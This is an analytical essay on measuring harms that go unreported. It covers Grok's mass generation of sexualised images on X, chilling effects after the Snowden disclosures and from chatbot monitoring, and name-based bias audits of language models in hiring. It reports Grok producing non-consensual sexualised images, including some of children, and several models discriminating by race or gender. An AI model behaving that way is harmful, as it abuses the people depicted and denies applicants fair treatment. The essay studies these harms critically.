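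The European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had met this duty for Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

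The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. The next step would normally be preliminary findings. X could respond to these before the European Commission made a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of X's worldwide annual turnover. In a case about scam advertisements, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta more than two and a half years after opening proceedings (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The €120 million fine that X is contesting, described in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), comes from an earlier case against X.

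### Estimates of different things

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published by the non-profit AI Forensics, gave an early estimate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse, and the New York Times each published an estimate on 22 January. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, covered the weeks after the restrictions.

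| Estimate | Period | Sample and classifier | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images; Google's Gemini, with 100 images checked by hand | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Random 20,000 of 4.6 million images; AI-assisted | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in revealing clothing (including swimwear) or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, about 3 million |
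| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | 525,000 images from 1–7 January; two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image; an AI model, then human review of every flagged case | A user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied | 3.05% of conversations |

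The two January totals differ mainly in whom they include. The Independent reported that almost two million of CCDH's three million images showed women, which is close to the New York Times figure. CCDH's two extra days and its definition may explain the remaining difference.

The 3% is compatible with the 65% because the Delft study began after the restrictions and used a narrower definition. A picture of an invented woman in a bikini could count for CCDH but not for Fontana and colleagues. The share also depends on the denominator. The Delft cases make up 3% of conversations with a generated image but 0.07% of the 2 million conversations collected, most of which were about something else.

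For the same reasons, the difference between 65% and 3% would be a poor estimate of what the restrictions achieved. AI Forensics measured minimal attire both times, so its figures offer a better comparison. Its report *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) says the share fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The number of such images must have fallen by an even larger proportion, because Grok was also posting far fewer images overall.

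### The source of 6,700 images an hour

The figure of 6,700 images an hour comes from Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes, though later texts credit it to different organisations. Oh analysed the images that Grok's account posted on X during 24 hours on 5–6 January and counted those that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying". The figure appeared in Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), which other outlets reprinted. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* later dated the 24 hours to late December and changed "about 6,700" to "as many as 6,700".

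Oh's rate is compatible with the January totals. The New York Times figure works out at about 8,300 images an hour and CCDH's at about 11,400, though both are averages over longer periods and use different definitions. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a much lower figure from the company Copyleaks, which found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, but only in the stream of images it observed.

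Oh's comparison with other websites is ambiguous. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg story, gives an average of 79 images an hour for "the other top five websites". heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* reports this as their combined output, which would make Grok's about 85 times as large. If each site averaged 79, Grok's output was only 17 times their combined output.

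### How the Delft study reached 3%

X had refused the researchers' request for data under the Digital Services Act. They instead used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times and saved about 20 recent conversations per visit. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the images were still available for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and one researcher reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those leaves 1,469, or 2.94% of the 50,041.

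The true share could be higher. X may have removed the worst images, so in principle all 1,436 conversations with missing images could have been abusive, which would make the share 5.8%. The model may also have missed some cases. If one in a hundred of the conversations it did not flag was abusive, that would add about 470 and bring the share to 4%. Each visit also saved roughly the same number of conversations, so a conversation at a busy hour was less likely to be sampled than one at a quiet hour. If abuse was more common at busy hours, the study underestimates its share.

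Nine accounts made a fifth of the confirmed requests, and without them the share would be about 2.4%. X could reduce the abuse noticeably by suspending such accounts, if their owners did not open new ones.

### From 20,000 images to three million

CCDH's calculation shows how a sample becomes a total. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures: 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised. CCDH's total implies that Grok made about 4.62 million images, so

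estimated total = 4.62 million × 12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 3.00 million

For a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval extends only about 30,000 images either side of the estimate. The interval for sexualised images of children is much wider relative to its estimate, because CCDH found only 101 in the sample. Those 101 scale up to about 23,300 images, with an interval from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

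These intervals cover only the luck of the draw and leave out mistakes by the classifier. Suppose it catches every sexualised image but wrongly flags a share f of the others. Then

true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (1 − f)

The table applies this to both totals. In the last column, f is the share of all other images wrongly flagged as sexualised images of children.

| False-positive rate (f) | All sexualised images | Sexualised images of children |
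|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 million | 23,300 |
| 0.1% | 3.00 million | 18,700 |
| 0.5% | 2.99 million | About 200 |
| 10% | 2.82 million | Impossible: it would produce about 2,000 flags, not 101 |

Correcting for a false-positive rate of 0.5% would hardly change the larger total but would nearly eliminate the smaller one. Checking 101 images by hand would remove most of that error from the smaller total, which most needs a human check and takes the least work to check. Missed images make a count too low. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary images and missed 10% of sexualised ones, the true total would be 3.18 million.

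The Delft study shows the same problem in real data. Its model wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the non-abusive conversations. Without human review, the researchers would have reported that 5.3% of conversations were abusive, instead of 3.05%. The same error rate would lower CCDH's figure of three million sexualised images by only about 40,000.

Even a perfect classifier could not establish whether the people depicted had consented. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* notes that CCDH did not analyse the requests and could not tell whether the original pictures were already sexual. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, nevertheless describes all three million as non-consensual. Vergnolle reports CCDH's estimate for children as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse,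 although 23,000 is the middle of a range and CCDH's category includes swimwear.

Many of the images were probably non-consensual. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were to someone else's post, but that figure includes ordinary questions to Grok as well as requests for images.

### Images are not people

Three million images could show three million people once each or 30,000 people a hundred times each. The second case would involve far fewer victims but probably much worse harm to each. Fontana and colleagues found that 86% of the confirmed conversations targeted one person, but this doesn't show how many conversations targeted the same person. They could count repeated targeting only for public figures whom the model could name. Among these, Billie Eilish and Sydney Sweeney were targeted most often, in 28 conversations each.

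The model classified 23% of the targets as private individuals, but it assigned the right public role in only 52% of the cases that researchers checked. X could produce a more reliable figure by counting the different accounts whose photographs users had asked Grok to sexualise. Outsiders would have to match faces, which would mean building a facial recognition database of the victims.

### What people would have made with other tools

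The increase on X was large. Even if all 311,762 images from the nine days before the surge had been sexualised images of women, the number of such images would still have risen by about 1.5 million in the next nine days. But some users might otherwise have gone to dedicated "nudify" sites. Ten of these sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) later found 181 such sites with over 40 million unique monthly visitors. The two studies covered different sites, and one counted visits while the other counted visitors, so their figures don't show how much traffic grew.

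The dates of X's restrictions offer a way to estimate substitution:

substitution share = rise in images made with other tools ÷ fall in images made with Grok

The rise in output elsewhere should be measured against a forecast of what would have happened without the restriction. If Grok's output fell by 100,000 images a day and output elsewhere rose 15,000 above the forecast, the substitution share would be 15%. Applying that share to the New York Times figure would leave about 1.5 million images that nobody would have made without Grok.

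Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used a method that could produce the forecast. They studied two events in spring 2025: the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against publishing such images, and a week later the large deepfake forum MrDeepfakes closed. They predicted activity on other sites with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other pornography subforums that had followed the same trend as the deepfake subforum before the events. One site then had 737 more deepfake posts a week than predicted.

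Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret this mainly as activity moving between sites. But MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years, so its users alone probably don't explain the rise. Activity had also begun to climb in March, before either event, perhaps because Britain was enforcing an online safety law.

A Grok study would face similar problems. The two restrictions came within a week of each other, and the first was only partly effective. Many users could switch to Grok's own app or website, where AI Forensics found they could make more explicit images than on X. Those images are mostly private, so only xAI could count them and check whether the same people had moved. It might help to compare traffic to nudify sites between countries, because X blocked edits of real people everywhere but blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal.

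Even a good estimate of substitution would measure what people did after losing Grok, not what they would have done if X had never launched the feature. Some people may have discovered image abuse through the surge and then looked for other tools. They would raise the measured substitution share and make Grok's contribution look smaller, even though Grok had created their demand.

### Who stopped posting

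No count of images includes the photographs that women decided not to post. Petter writes in *If women quit X because of Grok's deepfake nudes, the predators win* that women were abandoning the site. Others needed it for their work. A costume performer called Mikomi told Bloomberg that X was "vital" to hers, even though blocking Grok had not stopped people from altering her pictures. An influencer said the abuse got worse when she criticised it.

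Total activity on X would not reveal such losses. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. Thousands of women could have stopped posting while extra activity from people making the images, and from people arguing about them, more than offset the drop.

X could look for withdrawal in its own records by comparing how much targeted users' posting changed after the abuse with the change among similar users who were not targeted. This comparison would underestimate the loss if women who were not targeted also stopped posting photographs after seeing what happened to those who were. Surveys could add users' reasons, which posting records lack.

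## Self-censorship: what people report and what traffic data show

In law, a chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, reading or participation because they fear being watched, punished or abused. Researchers can ask people whether they have held back, or check records of what people post, read and search for to see if activity is lower than expected. Survey results depend on who answers and how they understand the question, and activity can be lower for reasons other than fear.

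### A survey of women in public life

The most prominent recent survey appears in *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a report for UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. It analysed answers collected from 641 women in 119 countries between August and November 2025. Among respondents, 41% said online abuse had led them to self-censor on social media, and 19% said it had led them to do so at work. Another question found that 6% had been targeted with deepfakes or other manipulated images. The table gives the figures by profession. Respondents could choose more than one profession.

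| | Journalists and media workers | Human rights defenders and activists | Writers and other public communicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted with deepfakes or manipulated images | 4.5% | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Self-censor on social media | 45.3% | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| Self-censor at work | 21.7% | 20.4% | 25.6% |

A similar survey in 2020 covered only journalists and media workers. In that survey 30% of the women said they self-censored on social media, so the rate had risen by half in five years. Posetti and colleagues tested the rise with a two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap between two percentages with the gap that chance alone would usually produce:

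z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ is 0.30 among 714 respondents, p₂ is 0.453 among 351, and p, the rate in both groups combined, is about 0.35. The difference is 0.153 and the denominator is about 0.031, so z is about 4.9. If the true rate had been the same in both years, two random samples would differ by at least this much roughly once in a million attempts.

But neither group was a random sample. UN Women, UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists distributed the survey through their networks and partner organisations, and used "snowballing", in which participants help recruit others. They also invited people from the 2020 survey who had agreed to take part in future research, so the groups overlap and are not independent.

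The overlap in respondents is probably a minor problem. People who answer twice tend to give similar answers, which makes the estimated difference between the years more precise than the formula implies. Snowball sampling makes it less precise, because colleagues who recruit each other often share an employer, a country and a set of attackers. Still, the rise would remain significant unless the sampling variance were more than six times what the formula gives.

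A bigger problem is that people chose whether to answer. Suppose 30% of all women journalists self-censored in both years, and the 2020 survey measured this correctly. If self-censoring women were about twice as likely as the others to take the 2025 survey, that survey would still have shown 45%, and no significance test could detect the bias. Posetti and colleagues also analyzed only the 874 people of all genders who answered every key question, out of 1,588 valid responses, and people with much to say about abuse may have been more willing to finish.

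UN Women's press release, *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020*, says that nearly half of women journalists report self-censorship on social media. It leaves out the report's statement that the results are "not generalizable".

### Women who have already left

Selection could also hide harm if the worst-affected people leave the group being surveyed. Suppose 300 of 1,000 women journalists self-censor. If 100 of those 300 leave the profession, a perfect survey of the remaining 900 would find that 22% self-censor, down from 30%.

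The UN Women survey did reach some people who had left their profession. One respondent, a journalist and community organiser, had resigned in December 2023 because she could not cope with the pressure, and was living on rice porridge. But professional networks are a poor way to find such people. A survey could instead start from old membership lists or bylines and trace everyone named, including those who no longer publish.

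### How much of the rise is due to AI

The survey did not isolate AI's contribution to the rise in self-censorship, but its figures limit how much of the rise could come from journalists who were themselves targeted with deepfakes or manipulated images. Only 4.5% of the journalists had been targeted this way. Even if all of them self-censored for that reason alone, and none would have done so in 2020, they would account for 4.5 points of the 15-percentage-point rise.

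Deepfakes could still have contributed more, because women who see a colleague attacked may censor themselves before anyone targets them. Other uses of AI may also matter, since a quarter of all the women surveyed reported some form of AI-assisted abuse. Posetti and colleagues also point to rising authoritarianism and to platforms that amplify misogyny, both of which could have increased self-censorship without generative AI.

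To separate these causes, the researchers could follow the women who answered both surveys and ask what had changed for each. They could also randomly split a new sample in half, describe to each half an attack on a fictional journalist that used either a real photograph or a deepfake, and ask whether respondents would still publish a story that might provoke the same attackers. This experiment would isolate the effect of a deepfake on stated intentions, but not on what journalists eventually publish.

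### What harassment research has learned

Researchers who study workplace harassment have faced these measurement problems for decades, and they learned early that fewer people report harassment when a survey uses the word. Ilies and colleagues (2003) pooled earlier studies in *Reported Incidence Rates of Work-Related Sexual Harassment in the United States* and found that 24% of women said they had been sexually harassed at work. When surveys listed specific behaviours instead, 58% reported at least one that could count as harassment.

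One journalist may apply the term "self-censorship" to softening a joke and another only to abandoning an investigation. More precise survey questions would ask how often in the past month someone deleted a draft, declined an interview, dropped a story or decided against posting a photograph. The answers would also be easier to compare between years, because the meaning of "deleted a draft" is less likely to change than the meaning of "self-censorship".

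Official complaints miss most cases. In the UN Women survey, a quarter of the women had reported online abuse to the police, and only 10% of those said it had led to charges, so court files would include two or three of every 100 women. Among women journalists, the share who had gone to the police rose from 11% in 2020 to 22% in 2025. That change would have doubled the number of victims in police files even if abuse had not increased.

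Police responses can add to self-censorship. Of the women who went to the police, 24% said officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects or moving to a less visible job. A researcher who recorded only the original abuse would miss this additional cause.

The frequency of abuse matters as well as its severity. In *Harmful Workplace Experiences and Women's Occupational Well-Being*, Sojo, Wood and Genat (2016) combined 88 studies and found that frequent, less intense mistreatment was about as closely linked to poor well-being as rarer, more intense mistreatment. A yes-or-no question about whether someone has ever received abuse doesn't distinguish a woman who got one insulting message from one who gets 50 a day.

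### From harassment to careers

Some studies follow people long enough to measure the effects of harassment. *The Economic and Career Effects of Sexual Harassment on Working Women* (McLaughlin, Uggen and Blackstone, 2017) draws on a long-running study of people who were in ninth grade in St Paul, Minnesota, in 1988. The women were around 30 when they were asked about harassment. About 80% of those who reported severe harassment changed jobs within two years, compared with a little over half of other working women.

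After adjusting for other differences, the researchers put the ratio at 6.5. This must be an odds ratio, because more than half of the others left too, so harassed women can't have been 6.5 times as likely to leave. Job changes accounted for about 35% of the link between harassment and later financial stress. In interviews, some women described moving into lower-paid fields where they expected less harassment.

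The design has two strengths that the UN Women survey lacks. The researchers chose the participants when the women were teenagers, long before any harassment at work, and kept following them after they left a job. But the study covered only a few hundred women from one city, and a badly run workplace could cause both harassment and resignations.

In *Sexual Harassment and Gender Inequality in the Labor Market*, Folke and Rickne (2022) linked answers from nationally representative Swedish surveys to official records of each person's employer and pay, so they did not have to rely on people's memories of what happened next. Women reported more harassment in workplaces dominated by men, where pay was relatively high. Women who reported harassment in the surveys were more likely to move to workplaces with more women and lower pay, and a company's complaints file would not show that lost income.

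In an experiment with hypothetical job offers, people avoided workplaces where someone of their own sex had been harassed. This effect on bystanders is both diffuse and counterfactual. A woman who hears about the harassment and never applies does not appear in the workplace's records and would not describe herself as a victim.

A similar study of AI-generated abuse could follow a group of journalists chosen before any attack and link their survey answers to their bylines, employers and earnings. An AI developer doesn't have those records, but it could tell researchers when it released or restricted an image-editing feature, which would let them check whether careers changed afterwards.

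### Reading about terrorism after the Snowden disclosures

Courts and scholars have long doubted that anyone could measure chilling effects. In 1972 the US Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough to bring a case against army surveillance, and in 2013 it dismissed a challenge to surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) partly on the same ground. A few months later, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which revealed that the agency was collecting internet users' data on a huge scale. The leaks gave researchers a date on which many people learned that they might be watched.

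Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared Wikipedia traffic before and after that date. He chose 48 English-language articles, such as "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "jihad", that matched terrorism-related keywords the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Together they received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Their combined views averaged 2.78 million a month before the disclosures and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19%.

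A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead if traffic was already rising or falling. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views = starting level + (trend × month) + jump + (change in trend × months since the event)

The last two terms apply only after the event. The baseline is the first line extended past June 2013. The method needs no untreated group, but it assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else changed it at the same time.

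With all 48 articles, the estimated immediate loss was 995,085 monthly views, about a third of the May 2013 total. Because the article on Hamas had received enormous traffic during two wars in Gaza, Penney repeated the analysis without it. The immediate loss was then 693,617 views, or 24%, and the trend reversed from a gain of 41,421 views each month to a loss of 26,092.

The reversal in trend is weaker evidence of a chilling effect than the initial drop. Treating it as a lasting effect assumes that views would otherwise have kept rising by 41,421 every month. After a year, the model implies a gap of about 1.5 million views a month, more than twice the initial drop, and much of that gap comes from extending a trend line fitted to 17 months of data.

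### What the comparison articles add

All of English Wikipedia lost 15% of its views in June 2013, so much of the fall was unrelated to terrorism. To isolate the rest, Penney chose the 30 terrorism articles that a separate panel of 415 internet users had rated most sensitive, leaving out one with an extreme month. He compared them with articles on domestic security agencies, on infrastructure such as bridges, and on popular subjects. Views of the terrorism articles fell 26%, or 25% after a correction for the similarity of neighbouring months. The right-hand column below shows this fall minus each comparison group's fall.

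| Comparison | Fall in June 2013 | Extra fall in terrorism articles |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure articles | 2% | 24 points |
| Security articles, with the correction | 7% | 18 points |
| All English Wikipedia | 15% | 11 points |
| Security articles, without the correction | 19% | 7 points |

The extra fall could therefore be between 7 and 24 points, before allowing for sampling error. The relevant test is whether 26% differs reliably from 19%, but Penney instead stresses that the fall in the security articles was not statistically significant.

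Device use complicates the comparison with Wikipedia as a whole. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes that the study counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain part of the downward trend after June, but is unlikely to explain a sudden drop within a month. The comparison articles control for the shift better than Wikipedia's total traffic, which Penney describes as covering all platforms.

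### The argument in court

The study became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought against the NSA. The Justice Department hired a statistician to criticise the study. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, found that monthly traffic peaked before May 2013 for 35 of the 48 articles and in May for only two. He argued that adding up traffic for such different articles had created a pattern that few of them showed individually.

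The count of peaks is a weaker objection than it sounds, because monthly views are erratic and one busy month in 2012 does not rule out a general fall in June 2013. Salzberg also objects that only half of the monthly totals lie within the model's 95% confidence interval. But a confidence interval around a trend line shows the uncertainty about the line, so it can be narrow even when individual months vary widely.

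His objection about timing is stronger. The model assumes a single break in June, so a decline that began earlier would look like an effect of the disclosures. Without the Hamas article, total views peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. The article on ammonium nitrate, an explosive ingredient, had 138,363 views that month, against an average of about 49,000 in March and May. If the bombing raised interest in terrorism for a few weeks, it would have lifted the end of the pre-June trend line and made the June drop look larger. Articles about bridges would not show the same rise and fall, so comparing against them can't correct for it.

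Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, responds that Salzberg relied on the wrong articles. The four that Salzberg singled out, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, were among those people had rated least sensitive. Traffic to each of the four most sensitive articles fell in June, and traffic to the one on ammonium nitrate still fell after Penney replaced its April figure with the average of the neighbouring months. He also compared models that placed the break in the traffic trend in March, April, May or June. This comparison can help date the change, but even a clear result for June could not show that fear of surveillance caused it.

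If people avoided the articles out of fear, the most sensitive ones should have lost the largest share of their views. In Penney's original figures, the 30 sensitive articles lost 26%. Subtracting them from the full set of 47 leaves 17 articles, nearly all with low ratings, which lost about 468,000 views, or roughly 23%. The calculation is approximate because it mixes actual and predicted views for May, but the small difference suggests that something other than fear, such as fading interest in terrorism, explains much of the fall.

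How long any effect lasted is also uncertain. Salzberg added data from July 2015 to November 2018 and found no long-term decline. But if the later figures include phone users, they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

A modest chilling effect is still the best explanation for part of the drop, but Penney's data don't establish that it was as large as 25–30%. Because the data count page views, they also can't show whether many people read a little less or a few stopped altogether. Some readers may have read about the same subjects elsewhere.

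### Searches that might cause trouble

A study of Google searches addresses sensitivity better. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, examined 282 search terms in 11 countries. The terms consisted of keywords from the same government department, embarrassing terms, and Google's most popular searches of 2013. In the 2015 version of the paper, nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on measures including how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government.

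The researchers then compared the weekly popularity of each term before and after 6 June 2013. They allowed for each term's usual popularity, differences between countries and anything that affected all searches in a given week. The popularity of terms with an above-average risk of getting someone in trouble with the government fell by 2.1 points relative to the others, on an index that averaged 13. In the United States alone, the drop was 3.3 points.

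Two further checks make coincidence less likely. When the researchers pretended that the disclosures had happened in June 2012, they found no effect, which counts against a seasonal pattern. They also repeated the analysis with only the five weeks on either side of the real date, which leaves out the weeks immediately after the Boston bombing, and the American effect was almost as large. Interest in the bombing could still have been fading in May, but that is a less convincing explanation here than for the Wikipedia data.

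The size of the effect is hard to state. A fall of 2.1 points from 13 is about 16%, but the paper's introduction gives roughly 10%, and Penney cites 5% from the same research. Google publishes only an index of relative popularity, so outsiders can't convert any of these figures into a number of searches. One news report claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called that a wild exaggeration of a "small but definite" change.

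Some searches may have moved to other services. The private search engine DuckDuckGo had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013, but sensitive searches are also a tiny share of the total, and the people who make them have the most reason to switch. A small movement of users could therefore explain a noticeable part of the fall on Google, and those users would have lost little by switching.

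Other records suggest that most people soon stopped thinking about the disclosures. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* examined American searches on Microsoft's Bing, visits to web pages, and use of privacy tools. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23% but returned to their earlier level by the second week. Use of Tor, which hides a person's location and browsing, rose by up to 10% for only a few weeks. These findings make a large and permanent change in reading habits less plausible, but they don't contradict a chilling effect, because someone can avoid a subject without looking up privacy or installing anything.

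### When stated and observed avoidance differ

Surveys about surveillance also suggest that people censor themselves, but they can't be used to estimate how much less people read. In a November 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, cited by Marthews and Tucker, 28% of the American members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the surveillance disclosures. Writers have unusual reasons to worry about surveillance, and those who worried most may have been the most likely to respond.

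Penney asked his panel of 415 how likely they would be to avoid each terrorism topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1, very unlikely, to 5, very likely. He interprets this as a sign that people would avoid the topics, because it was higher than the panel's other ratings. But it is below the scale's midpoint of 3, so the average answer was slightly closer to very unlikely than to very likely.

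An average like this is compatible with a chilling effect. If nine people in ten would read as before and one would stop, the average answer would suggest that avoidance was unlikely, yet traffic would fall by 10%. Surveys should report the share of people at the top of the scale as well as the average. A study that surveyed people and, with their consent, recorded their browsing could show whether those who expect to avoid a topic actually do.

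### Questions people do not ask a chatbot

Chatbots raise the same problem in a more personal setting. People ask them about illness, debt, crimes committed against them and suicidal thoughts, and developers scan conversations for signs of misuse or danger. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* that staff may review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and may refer imminent threats to the police. Such monitoring could prevent serious violence, but it could also deter many more people from asking lawful questions, a diffuse harm caused by the safeguard itself.

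No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure self-censorship among chatbot users as directly as the Wikipedia and Google studies measured changes in reading and searching. The earlier results make it plausible that some chatbot users hold back, but they are a poor guide to how many. An hour of conversation about a marriage reveals more than a search for "car bomb", so monitoring might deter chatbot users more. But it might also deter them less, because many may not know about the monitoring or may value the answer enough to accept it.

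A developer could run an interrupted time series on its own logs, counting conversations on lawful but sensitive subjects each week before and after it announced a change in monitoring, and comparing them with conversations about cooking or spreadsheets. Unlike Penney, it could count people as well as views and separate phones from computers. But August 2025 would be a difficult test, because OpenAI also replaced its GPT-4o model that month, and some people who used that model for emotional support may have left because of the change in model.

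A randomised trial would avoid the problem. Every user would keep the ordinary privacy notice, and a random half would also see a short, accurate reminder of when staff may read a conversation. The developer would compare how many people in each group raised sensitive subjects over the next month. The comparison would have to include people who stopped using the chatbot, since leaving might be the clearest sign of a chilling effect.

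If 2% of users normally raise one of these subjects in a month, and the reminder reduced that to 1.8%, the trial would need about 73,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Almost no one but a company with millions of users could run a trial that large. The trial would also measure only the effect of the reminder. It would miss the self-censorship of people who already knew about the monitoring and had stopped asking sensitive questions before the trial began.

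Surveys could reach some people who censor themselves, provided the question is about a specific act: "In the past month, was there something you wanted to ask a chatbot but did not, because someone might read it?" People may hesitate to admit even this, but a list experiment lets them answer without revealing whether they did it. One random group sees four harmless statements and says how many are true of them, without saying which. A second group sees the same four plus a statement about the unasked question. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20% of people have held back a question. The method needs large samples because answers to the harmless statements add noise.

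Even an accurate count of unasked questions would not measure the harm. Someone who takes a medical worry to a doctor instead may be better off, while someone who asks nobody may miss treatment. If a person planning an attack stops asking for help, the safeguard has worked. A developer would therefore need to count lawful and dangerous requests separately, and survey a sample of the people who held back about what they did instead.

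## Hiring and social media: how economists measure losses nobody reports

People who decide not to ask a chatbot a question know that they held back, so researchers can ask about it in a survey. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know why the employer chose someone else, and a student who feels left out may not connect that feeling to an app she has never installed. Economists have found ways to estimate both kinds of loss without relying on victims to report them.

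### Applications that differ only in the name

In a correspondence audit, researchers send out made-up job applications that are identical except for one feature, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. If one version gets more callbacks than chance would explain, that feature must be the cause. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago for a 2004 audit, and applications with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in callback rates. At that rate, an applicant with a distinctively Black name loses about one callback in every 63 applications, too few to notice from their own rejections.

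In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same kind of audit on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers gave each model one applicant at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

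Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results lose significance after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the other 12 models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods reversed the bias. That is plausible, but their evidence of the earlier bias comes from only one 2023 model.

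Researchers auditing a model can show it the same application under both names and observe both potential outcomes, which is impossible in a trial on people. This reveals changes in individual decisions that the average gap hides. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black names by 3.0 percentage points overall, but the name changed its decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. These figures imply that about 2,180 of the changes favoured the Black applicant and about 1,460 favoured the White applicant. Even the later models with no significant gap changed their decision in at least 2% of pairs. Some of these changes may be reactions to a particular name rather than to race. Comparing decisions within pairs of White names, and within pairs of Black names, would show how many.

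### From a model's answers to a lost job

The results may also depend on how researchers ask the question. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) notes that earlier audits disagreed about whether models favour or penalise minority applicants. It tested models on job applications, loan applications and medical cases that differed only in the name. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the audit's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and asking for a rating instead of a ranking affected results about as much as changing the name did. Gao and colleagues used one prompt and one format, so the gaps they found may not hold for software that ranks applicants.

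A name audit would also miss other clues to who someone is. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other research in which the prose of a résumé revealed demographic identity even after identifying details were removed.

Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger than the 1.6-point gap at real companies. But the importance of a gap in points depends on what share of applicants are selected. A 2-point drop eliminates nearly 30% of a group's callbacks if 7 in 100 applicants would otherwise get one, but under 3% if 70 in 100 would.

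Above all, the audit compares the model's decision with the one it would have made about the same person under another name. For many rejected applicants, the baseline that matters is whether a human recruiter would have called them back. A model that treats all names alike may still reject people a recruiter would have hired, and a biased model may be less biased than the recruiter it replaces.

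In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. An audit of general-purpose models can make such claims more or less plausible, but it can't show what Workday's software did. With its customers' permission, a developer could get closer to real hiring by finding screening instructions in its logs and replaying them with the applicants' names swapped. It would still need the employers' records to learn who got the job.

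### How a cover letter loses its meaning

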